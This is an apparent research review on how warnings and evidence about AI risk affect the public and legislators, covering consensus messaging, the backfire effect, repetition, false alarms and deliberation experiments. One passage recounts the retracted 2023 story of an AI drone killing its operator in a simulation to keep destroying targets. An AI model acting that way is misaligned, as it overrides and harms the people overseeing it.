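Supplying facts has the clearest effects on subjects people have never thought much about. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark (2016) asked 270 people in San Diego how global warming works, and not one could give the basic mechanism, in which sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb that radiation and slow its escape. In their experiments, a 400-word explanation improved understanding and made people, including conservatives, more likely to accept that warming is happening. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught students the science of genetic modification for five weeks, and the students became more favourable to modified food.

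In the nanotechnology experiment, people who read a balanced list of risks and benefits split by worldview. Ranney and Clark instead explained a mechanism, which gives people fewer competing points to choose between. Teaching mechanisms may therefore be less likely to divide people than teaching lists of pros and cons, though nobody has compared the two directly on one subject.

Many people have basic misconceptions about AI. In a 2025 poll for the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, almost half of respondents thought that ChatGPT looks up exact answers in a database, and fewer than a third chose the correct description, that it predicts words from patterns in text. Someone who pictures a database will find it hard to see how such a system could do something its makers did not intend. An explanation of how developers train these systems could change that person's mind where a stronger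 warning would not. The change might not last, however. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a short statement's effects on policy preferences had disappeared within two months.

### Mental models

To correct a misconception, a communicator has to know what it is. In the 1990s a group at Carnegie Mellon University that included Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and Ann Bostrom developed a method for finding out. Researchers first draw a diagram of what experts think causes a risk and what reduces it. They then interview a few dozen members of the public, starting with an open request such as "tell me about radon" to avoid suggesting answers. Next, they use a larger survey to measure how common each belief is. Finally, they write a text that addresses the gaps and errors that matter for people's decisions, and test it on new readers.

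Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. It decays within days, so a house is safe soon after its owner stops more gas from getting in. The interviews showed that some people believed radon contaminated a house permanently, as a spilled chemical might. People who believe this have no reason to test for radon, because they think nothing could be done about a bad result. An expert might never have thought to mention that the gas decays quickly. When the group tested brochures designed in this way against the government's own, readers generally learned more from the new ones.

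The method refines the deficit model more than it rejects it, because it still treats experts as right and looks for gaps in what the public knows. It would have served Wynne's farmers badly, because the experts' diagram would have been based on the wrong type of soil.

Researchers have so far done more interviewing than rewriting on AI. In *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to describe AI with a metaphor. They collected over 12,000 responses in 12 months and sorted them into 20 common metaphors, ranging from a tool to a thief. Over the year, the descriptions became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. A person's metaphor and the qualities it implied also predicted whether they trusted AI, accounting for about a fifth of the variation.

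People who think of a chatbot as a friend may trust it too much, while those who think of it as a tool may assume that it does only what its user wants. A warning about loss of control would have to start by addressing a different assumption in each group. Cheng and colleagues did not write such warnings, so it is unknown whether they would work better than a single text for everyone.

### Citizens' panels and deliberative polls

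Public dialogue needs a procedure for choosing participants, or mostly people with strong opinions turn up. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on genetically modified crops that anyone could attend. Those who took part were overwhelmingly hostile to the crops, but Pidgeon and Poortinga found more ambivalence in the wider public.

Organisers of citizens' panels choose members at random, in numbers that match the makeup of the population. The members spend several days hearing from experts who disagree, talk in small groups with a moderator, and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, participants answer a questionnaire before and after the discussion instead of writing recommendations. In the better studies, a comparison group answers the same questions without attending. When about 500 American voters met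 for a weekend in 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive issues, while a comparison group did not.

Most of the large public deliberations on AI took place in 2023 and 2024. Meta and Stanford University held a forum on chatbots in 2023 with 1,545 people from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Afterwards, participants were somewhat more likely to think AI has a positive effect. Belgium assembled 60 randomly chosen citizens in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. They met over three weekends and sent the government non-binding recommendations on Europe's AI policy.

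A public deliberation in Taiwan has perhaps the best claim to have changed a law. In 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who volunteered discussed online fraud and AI-made fakes in small video groups. They favoured strong duties for internet platforms, and within months the legislature passed an anti-fraud act that makes platforms verify who pays for advertisements. But the government already wanted to stop fake celebrity advertisements, so the panel may have helped it justify the law more than it gave it a new idea.

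A company can act on public input faster than a legislature can. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. This model did as well as the company's standard version on language and mathematics tests, and showed less social bias.

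These exercises are hard to use as evidence on how people respond to warnings. Participants hear many speakers, read briefing papers and talk to strangers, so a change of opinion has no single cause. Few of the exercises included questions about human extinction. Even a randomly selected panel of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly.

### Sending an AI agent instead

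Panels are slow and expensive, which limits how many people can take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could stand in for participants. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In their system, an AI agent interviews a person about a policy question, then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. Another agent drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

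The researchers asked 746 Americans to divide a budget between four priorities on an AI safety topic. For AI and privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their own data. Everyone tried three procedures in random order. In one, they joined a discussion themselves, with four AI agents that played other citizens. In another, an agent represented them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

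Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with the agents at 6.9 and with the single system at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion, a figure that comes from one questionnaire. The agents closed a little under 60% of the standardised gap on the direct 10-point comparison, and about 40% on ratings during the discussion. They closed 82% of the gap in fairness, where the difference between agents and direct discussion was no longer statistically significant.

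People's own budgets also moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agents had spoken for them. Without a group that filled in the budget twice with no discussion in between, we can't tell how much of this was persuasion and how much was inconsistency. But inconsistency should affect both procedures equally, so the 1.5-point difference between them suggests that taking part changes opinions slightly more than being represented.

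The more troubling results come from 5,947 discussions in which AI systems also played the citizens. A citizen's influence was measured by how closely the final budget matched what that citizen had wanted. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences across the four priorities, so a citizen who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got four equal shares would score 80. Citizens scored higher when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did agents built on one company's model. In the human study, 80% of participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation of the system.

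No government or company had promised to adopt the budgets, and no procedure in the study involved several people talking to one another. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans. The study therefore shows that many people would accept being consulted about AI in this way, but not whether the resulting policies would be good or whether people would trust them once real money was at stake.

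### The gateway belief model

Unlike panels, in which a few people study a subject for days, consensus messaging gives the whole public one fact that takes a few seconds to read, the share of experts who agree. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues set out the theory behind it, the gateway belief model. In the model, people learn that more experts agree than they had thought. This changes their own beliefs and how much they worry, which in turn raises their support for action.

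In the 2015 experiment, 1,104 Americans estimated the share of climate scientists who think humans are causing climate change. Most of them then read that the true figure is 97%, and their average estimate rose from about 67% to 80%. Their own beliefs, worry and support for action rose by much less. Kahan objected in 2017 that the link between higher estimates and these changes rested on correlations. People who thought more scientists agreed were also more worried, but those who had read the 97% figure hardly differed from the control group in their beliefs or support for action.

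Larger studies have partly supported both sides. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024) found that the climate message raised perceived consensus by *d* = 0.47, personal belief in climate change by 0.06 and worry by 0.05. It did not directly increase support for public action. If the message changed belief only by changing perceived consensus, each standard deviation increase in perceived consensus raised belief by about 0.13 standard deviations (0.06 ÷ 0.47). The gateway effect therefore exists but is small. Kahan's theory predicted that the message would drive people with opposing values further apart, but most experiments have not found this.

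Consensus messages can have a larger effect when they bear on a choice people are about to make. In the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. People who learned the true figure were about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference lasted for the nine months of the study. They had been badly wrong about the views of a group they trusted, and they could act on the correction by getting vaccinated.

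### Is there a consensus on AI risk to report?

A consensus message needs a percentage, which requires a defined group of experts and a clear claim. The 2023 statement on extinction cannot provide one, because its signatories are not a random sample and there is no record of how many people would have refused to sign. Surveys have a defined group of respondents, but they do not show a consensus. Safety researchers and academics in Field's study gave very different answers on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, so the percentage would depend on whom the communicator counted. Climate scientists are the obvious experts on the climate, but no discipline is as clearly qualified to forecast what future AI will do.

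Accurately reporting experts' estimates might also reassure people. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The audience at the Harvard lecture initially gave an average of 50.5%, although they were asked about a scenario in which companies went ahead largely unimpeded. If people move towards the expert figure, as the gateway model predicts, many of the most worried would become less worried, while people who had assumed that no serious researcher gives extinction any real chance would become more worried.

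Experts come closer to agreement on narrower claims. In Field's survey, 77% of experts thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts feared that regulation would not go far enough. Neither figure is near 97%, and it is uncertain how people would respond to a message that experts are divided. In a survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced support for an environmental policy. On that evidence, telling people that 77% of experts agree might draw their attention to the other 23%.

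News coverage makes it hard to see how divided experts are. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts stood on each side of various questions. Those who also read one comment from each side, as in a typical news story, found it harder to tell questions on which experts nearly all agreed from those on which they were split. An article that quotes one researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and another who calls that science fiction could likewise make experts look evenly divided on whether AI poses serious risks at all. It would also leave out the large group who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth working to prevent.

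## Backfire and repetition, from 2005

Critics of the deficit model argued that facts often fail to change people's minds. In the 2000s, some psychologists and political scientists reported that some people seemed to believe a false claim more strongly after reading a correction. They called this a backfire effect, meaning that evidence shifts people's beliefs in the opposite direction to the one it supports, compared with people who did not see it. If the effect were common, correcting a false claim about AI could reinforce it, and warning sceptics about AI risks could make them more sceptical.

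### Three claims from a handbook

Many fact-checkers and campaigners learned about backfire from *The Debunking Handbook* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2011), a short, free guide that described three ways a correction could go wrong. The familiarity effect occurs because a writer who corrects a myth usually has to repeat it, which makes it more familiar. Readers may later forget the correction but recognise the myth, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. The overkill effect occurs because a simple myth is easier to take in than a long rebuttal, so three counter-arguments may work better than twelve. The worldview effect is an extreme form of motivated reasoning, in which people defend a threatened belief so hard that they become more certain of it.

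The evidence for the overkill effect was weak from the start. Cook and Lewandowsky relied on research in which people had to come up with three or twelve arguments themselves. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth argument may decide that the case is poor, but a reader who is given all twelve doesn't have that difficulty.

One of the studies cited for the worldview backfire effect looked at Republicans who believed that Saddam Hussein was linked to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only 2% changed their minds when they saw evidence against the link. This shows that people are stubborn, but it would show backfire only if the rest had become more confident in the link than similar people who saw no evidence.

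### Health claims with a false label

The main evidence for the familiarity effect came from an experiment on memory. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, showed health claims on a screen to 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. One claim was that aspirin destroys tooth enamel. After each claim the word "true" or "false" appeared for a second and a half. Half of the claims appeared once and half appeared three times, with the label each time. Either half an hour or three days later, participants saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and said whether each was true, false or new. (All the claims were in fact true, because the researchers did not want to teach anyone false medical advice.)

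After three days, older adults remembered 28% of the claims labeled false as true if they had seen them once, and 40% if they had seen them three times. Repetition helped older adults who answered after half an hour, and young adults at both delays. Skurnik and colleagues concluded that older people forget the label before the claim stops feeling familiar.

The three-day result depends on about 16 older adults. Each saw nine "false" claims once and nine others three times, so the rise from 28% to 40% is about one extra mistake per person. The experiment also compared three warnings with one, and every claim had a label, so it cannot show that a warning is worse than no warning. A label alone is also easier to forget than a correction that explains why the claim is wrong.

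In a second experiment, Skurnik and colleagues showed some claims twice with question marks before labelling them "true" or "false" the third time. Twenty minutes later, older adults misremembered 35% of these "false" claims as true, compared with 24% of the "false" claims they had seen only once. Rumours often spread this way, since people may hear one several times before anyone checks it.

Cook and Lewandowsky cited the 2005 article for an experiment it doesn't report, in which people read a flyer about flu vaccine myths and some did worse on a quiz half an hour later. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues described that experiment in a 2007 chapter, and its full results never appeared in a journal.

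### Iraqi weapons and tax cuts

The best-known evidence for the worldview effect comes from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at an American Catholic university read an invented news story about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the story also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded. All the students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them.

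Among conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler also asked half the students to write about their own death first, to test the terror management theory described earlier, but this made no significant difference.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so if about half of them read the correction, the 32-point difference has a margin of error of about 32 points. The wording may also have contributed to the result. The correction said that Saddam Hussein had destroyed chemical weapons in the 1990s, and the statement said that he had hidden or destroyed them, so a hurried reader could have thought the correction supported the statement. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with a shorter correction and a simpler statement, conservatives who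 read the correction became less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons.

The 2006 study, with 197 students, did find backfire on another subject. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who saw no correction agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 67% of those who saw one. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference. But the correction mentioned "recent increases" in revenue before explaining that revenue was still low, so it gave readers some support for the false claim. A correction about stem cell research neither changed liberals' minds nor backfired. Nyhan and Reifler also mention a test about the war in Afghanistan that produced no significant results. In all, two of their five corrections backfired.

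### Larger tests

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested for the worldview effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. Participants read misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction, and no correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

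Testing three ideological groups on 52 issues gives 156 comparisons that could show a backfire. If corrections had no effect, about four would still show a statistically significant change in the wrong direction by luck, so finding none is strong evidence that the effect is rare. An earlier version of the study, which Poynter (2016) reported, covered 36 issues and found backfire on one, Iraqi weapons. That backfire disappeared when Wood and Porter simplified the wording.

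Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three more experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, one of them with a nationally representative sample. They also found no group whose views moved away from the evidence, even where theory predicted this would happen.

The familiarity effect also got little support from later research. Briony Swire, Ullrich Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) corrected myths and asked people about them up to three weeks later. Belief in the myths rose again over time, especially among people over 65, but stayed below its level before the corrections. Cook had posted the familiarity chapter online as *The Debunking Handbook Part 2* (2011), and in June 2017 he added a note about this newer research.

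Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, written by a larger team that included Cook and Lewandowsky, revised all three claims about backfire. The team wrote that determined attempts to produce backfire through familiarity alone had failed, and that mentioning a myth while refuting it can make the correction work better. The only direct test of the overkill effect had found that a larger number of relevant counter-arguments generally reduced false beliefs more. Danish politicians may be an exception, because they relied more on their existing attitudes when researchers gave them more evidence. The team called past concern about worldview backfire "disproportionate", though they cited one study in which information about climate policy backfired among Republicans.

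Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, likewise concluded that corrections generally make people's beliefs about specific claims more accurate. It noted that most of the evidence comes from laboratory and survey experiments in the United States. Responses may differ in countries where fewer people trust the press or the government.

### How measurement error can look like backfire

Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer reviewed this research in 2020 and concluded that backfire is not a robust phenomenon. They suspected that unreliable measurement explained some of the reports of backfire, because many studies had asked only one question about each belief.

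Suppose people rate their belief in a myth from 0 to 10, and a correction lowers everyone's true belief by half a point. People are also unsure which number to pick, so each answer varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The change between a person's two answers then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on −0.5, about 36% of people would seem to believe the myth more after the correction, even though it lowered everyone's true belief. Averaging each person's answers to four such questions would halve the random variation and reduce the share to 24%.

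Grouping people by their first answers can also mislead researchers. Some people give an extreme answer partly by chance, and they will probably give a more ordinary one next time. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, a group that starts two standard deviations above the average will be only 1.4 above it the second time, even if nobody has shown them anything. In a pre-post study of an AI warning, the most worried people would therefore tend to report less worry the second time, which a researcher could easily mistake for backfire.

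A comparison group that answers both times without seeing the message solves both problems, because its answers also vary at random. Nyhan and Reifler compared students who had read the correction with students who had not, so this kind of drift cannot explain their result. Small samples and ambiguous wording are more likely explanations.

### What remains

By 2021 Nyhan himself thought that other researchers and journalists had exaggerated the backfire effect. In *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, he wrote that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. But the improvement often fades, or politicians and the media repeat the false claim until people believe it again. Myths can therefore survive for years even if corrections don't strengthen them.

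Correcting people's factual beliefs also doesn't always change their opinions. Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood studied corrections of Donald Trump's 2016 claims about crime and unemployment. His supporters accepted the corrected figures but liked him no less. Someone could similarly accept a correction about how an AI system behaved in a test and still hold the same opinion about regulation.

People also keep using information after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment that Cook and Lewandowsky describe, people read a story about a warehouse fire that mentioned paint and gas cans on the premises. They later read that there had been none. They remembered this correction, but many still blamed the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. They did so less often if the story offered another cause, such as arson.

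An AI story from June 2023 might have had the same effect. News outlets reported that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation because he was stopping it from destroying its targets. The air force colonel who had told the story then said that he had "misspoken" and that it was only a thought experiment. If the warehouse result applies here, some readers who saw the correction would still think of the drone when asked why AI is dangerous. Readers who also learned where the story came from would have an explanation to replace it with.

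### Repeating something true

A correction works best if people forget the myth, so familiarity with the myth might weaken the correction. Familiarity should help a warning, however, because the person issuing the warning wants people to remember it.

Psychologists call the tendency to believe repeated statements the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings of the statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, while ratings of those that appeared only once did not rise. The effect was about the same for true and false statements. In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled later experiments and found an average effect of between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of a fear appeal.

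The benefit of repetition shrinks quickly, however. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the second showing raised belief the most, with each later one adding less. If warnings about AI work the same way, people who follow the news were mostly swayed by the first few repetitions, and further repetition matters mainly for people who have heard little. Repetition should also make opposing claims more believable, such as the claim that AI is just a tool.

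It is unclear how far the results of trivia experiments apply to AI. People usually have no opinion about trivia and no reason to care, so they have little besides familiarity to base a judgment on. With AI, they may also draw on their political party's position, their work or a source they trust. The experiments also measured only belief, not worry or action.

### Message fatigue

Repetition can also cause message fatigue, in which people grow tired of hearing the same warning and stop paying attention to it or avoid it. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same message about university spending one, three or five times. Students agreed with it more after three hearings than after one, but less again after five, when they had begun to argue with it.

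Health warnings that last for years make a better comparison, because few people hear the same AI warning five times in a row. Canada introduced large picture warnings on cigarette packets in 2001 and kept the same set for about a decade. Sara Hitchman and colleagues (2014) found that the warnings lost some of their effect on smokers over that time, but were still more effective than the small text warnings on American packets.

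Jiyeon So and her colleagues developed a questionnaire that asks people whether they have heard too much about a subject and whether the messages sound alike. People who report more of this fatigue also report paying less attention and feeling more reactance. But someone who never liked the advice may say he is tired of hearing it, so these correlations do not show that repetition caused the dislike.

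A weaker response to a repeated warning can also be reasonable. Ana raised her estimate of an AI danger from 10% to 31% after one insider's warning. If a second insider independently reaches the same conclusion, she should raise it to 64%. If the second is only repeating the first, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 31%. People who already know the arguments about AI risk may shift less for the same reason. An experimenter who saw only that Ana had stopped responding could not tell whether she was tired of the warnings or had already taken the argument into account.

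### False alarms

People may also respond less to warnings after a predicted harm does not happen. Tornado researchers have studied this most closely, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and about three-quarters are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that residents had stopped taking shelter.

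Survey evidence is less clear. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates did not match their own county's record. A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. But survey answers about behaviour are weaker evidence than deaths, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as having more tornadoes at night. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that false alarms cause harm.

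A false alarm should reduce trust in a forecaster more when the warning was more confident. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster knows what he is talking about, and expects no disaster if he does not. If the forecaster puts the chance of a disaster within ten years at 90% and none occurs, the listener's trust should fall from 50% to 9%. If the forecaster had put the chance at 10%, it should fall only to 47%.

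Many listeners never hear the probability an expert gives, or forget it. A person who remembers only that an expert said AI could be catastrophic may take each year without a catastrophe as evidence that the expert was wrong. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested whether stating the probability helps by having people decide when to treat roads against ice. A high rate of false alarms made participants trust the forecast less. But including the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than moderately reducing the false alarms did.

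AI warnings are harder to score than tornado warnings. The 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war set no date, so a year without disaster can't refute it, and only a disaster could confirm it. Dated forecasts, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, are more likely to fail visibly. People also disagree about whether a warning that led to precautions was false. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. A critic can call this a false alarm, while a defender can say that the delay did little harm and helped show whether the fear was justified.

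### Searches after AI warnings

Internet searches give some indirect evidence of whether the public is tiring of AI warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until then.

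Message fatigue would produce a high first peak and a weak second one, but so could other things. A diplomatic summit is a duller story than a warning of extinction from the heads of AI companies. People who looked up the subject in May had less need to do so in November. By 2025 many people were also asking chatbots such questions, which search data do not record. Google also reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a very popular term can make the others appear close to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the data as "illustrative but limited".

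The surge in August 2025 is more informative. It shows that people had not stopped paying attention to harm from AI in general, since many of them still looked for more information when a new kind of story had an identifiable victim.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 and 2025 in which around 60% of people were worried about losing control of AI. The polls differed in wording and in the countries they covered, so concern may have changed moderately, but there is no sign of a drop as steep as the one in searches after May 2023. People may therefore lose interest in a danger sooner than they stop believing in it.

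### An experiment on repeated AI warnings

The experiments by Roniger and by Battiston and colleagues cannot settle the question, because both showed each person a single message.

A better test would randomly divide a large panel into two groups and follow them for six months. Every two weeks, one group would receive a short warning about AI, and the other would receive an article of the same length on another subject. At the end, a random half of each group would read a new warning. If repetition wears people out, the new warning should have less effect on those who had already received a dozen.

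The new warning would have to concern a danger that the earlier ones had not mentioned, and participants would have to be asked about that danger specifically. Otherwise the first group might respond less only because they were already convinced. The researchers should also record how long people read, whether they trust the source and whether they do anything afterwards, such as write to a legislator. Fatigue ought to shorten reading time first, while lost credibility ought to lower trust first.

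Half of the first group could receive the same argument each time, and the other half could receive new evidence from different sources. This would show whether people tire of the subject or of hearing the same message. To study false alarms, the researchers could collect real AI predictions whose dates had passed, then randomly assign some people to hear about one that failed and others to hear about one that came true. They would then compare how the two groups respond to the next warning from the same source.

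Suppose the new warning raises support for a law by 4 percentage points among people who have not read the other warnings, and has no effect on the rest. The panel would need 4,900 people in each of the four groups, or 19,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Asking members about the law beforehand would reduce the total to about 10,000. If the warning lost only half of its effect among people who had read the others, the study would need four times as many people.

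The people most tired of the warnings would be the most likely to leave the study, so results from only those who stayed would make repetition look harmless. The researchers would therefore have to pay people to answer the final survey even if they had stopped opening the articles, and count everyone in the group they were first assigned to.

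## Legislators and officials given evidence, 2017 to 2026

Most of the experiments on fear, motivated reasoning and corrections tested students or members of survey panels. AI laws depend on legislators and officials, who may respond differently. Their experience with reports and statistics at work could make them better judges of evidence, but their political knowledge and public commitments could also make them better at explaining away evidence they don't like.

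### Danish councillors

In November 2014 a team of political scientists emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part in a set of survey experiments. In one, councillors saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school did better. The figures were raw counts, as in Kahan's gun-ban table, so councillors had to calculate the satisfaction rates, which were 84% for one school and 75% for the other. Some councillors read about "school A" and "school B", while others read about a public school and a private one. Danish parties have long argued over how far private firms should provide public services.

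About three-quarters of the councillors who saw only letters chose correctly, whatever they thought of private provision. The labels made accuracy depend on those views, both for schools and in a parallel test about road maintenance. Councillors with the strongest views were right 84–98% of the time when the figures supported their side, but only 38–61% when they did not. Distrust of the source is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had told them the figures were invented and asked them to judge from the table alone.

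Another table compared success rates at a public and a private rehabilitation centre for one, three or five kinds of injury, and the same centre was always ahead. When the private centre did better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one kind of injury to 50 with five. Most of that growth came from councillors who liked the answer, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, while the accuracy of those who disliked it changed little. When the public centre did better, the gap did not widen by a statistically significant amount. It is therefore safer to say that more data did not help the councillors who were misreading it than to say that more evidence makes politicians more biased, a claim that comes from the private-centre result.

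The same survey tested whether having to justify a judgement helps politicians, as it had helped people in the experiments that Kunda reviewed. The researchers showed 889 councillors a similar table about care for the elderly and told some of them that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The instruction widened the accuracy gap between councillors who liked the answer and those who disliked it, from 35 points to 54. Among ordinary Danes it seemed to narrow the gap, from 51 points to 34, though the evidence for this was weaker (*p* = 0.09).

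In a later experiment, councillors who expected to justify themselves spent 21% longer reading the information, so carelessness alone does not explain their bias. The stronger bias appeared only among councillors who had been in office for at least five years. They tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them and local circumstances otherwise. The researchers suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend a position, though they did not design the study to test this.

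The wording may also have encouraged it. Councillors had to say what they would emphasise to persuade the other person, and a politician could easily take that as an invitation to campaign. A different kind of accountability had better results in the United States, where Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to some state legislators in 2012 warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely than others to get a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards, although such ratings were rare in both groups.

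### Policymakers who followed the evidence

Other researchers have found politicians more open to evidence. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave American state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats, but in both cases policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the findings.

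*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) measured what legislators did instead of relying on survey answers, which commit them to nothing. A staff member of the veterans' caucus in an American state legislature briefed legislators one to one on randomly chosen bills. The briefings raised cosponsorship, where legislators put their names to a bill, by 60% over the usual rate. When the staff member pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, the legislators who heard about it were less likely to cosponsor or vote for that bill, so they were responding to what the briefings said and not just to the attention. But the briefings mainly convinced legislators who were already inclined to support a bill.

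Evidence can also change what governments do. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told a random group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay taxes. These mayors' municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish researchers tested whether councillors could read a table correctly, while Lee tested whether policymakers moved towards a conclusion they had been given. Suppose one legislator puts the chance that a policy works at 30% and another puts it at 70%, and a report leads each to add 10 points. Both have responded to the evidence, but they still disagree by 40 points. People can also miscalculate a percentage in their own favour more easily than they can misread a sentence that states what experts have found.

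The topics also differed. Few politicians' careers have depended on tax reminders or the details of veterans' bills, whereas Danish councillors regularly had to decide whether to hire private firms. Zelizer's briefer also worked for a bipartisan group of legislators, and his briefings had the most effect when the sender and receiver of the information were alike, an advantage that a table from a stranger lacks.

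If this explanation is right, evidence about AI should have the most effect on legislators who have not yet taken a position, because they have no past campaign for or against regulation to defend. A legislator who has never spoken about AI is in much the same situation as one hearing about an obscure veterans' bill.

Politicians may also overlook how uncertain the evidence is. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of studies of development programmes. Participants gave too little weight to the margins of error and changed their views more in response to good news than to bad. An official with the same habits might treat a tentative finding about an AI system as settled, or take a reassuring test result more seriously than a worrying one.

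### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The largest experiment on legislators and AI took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, nearly all of them. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics and society. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

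All the emails invited legislators to an online seminar on AI in December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link to the materials, registered for the seminar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical and economic versions did equally well among legislators of both parties. Offices in well-staffed legislatures responded more, and so did offices in states with little experience of AI policy. The second result fits the idea that evidence has more effect before people take positions, though offices new to a subject may simply have more to look up.

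These increases are relative, so they may correspond to very few offices. If 5% of offices had responded to the control email, expert information would have raised the figure to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%. Assuming each type of email went to a third of the offices, the 0.3-point difference between stories and expert information would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. There is good evidence that both did better than a plain introduction, but stories could be considerably better than expert information at getting attention, or somewhat worse.

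The emails about AI may also have done better than the control partly because of what they linked to. A fact sheet on AI or the story of a wrongful arrest is more tempting to click on than a think tank's home page. The person who clicked may have been an aide whose job is to open such emails.

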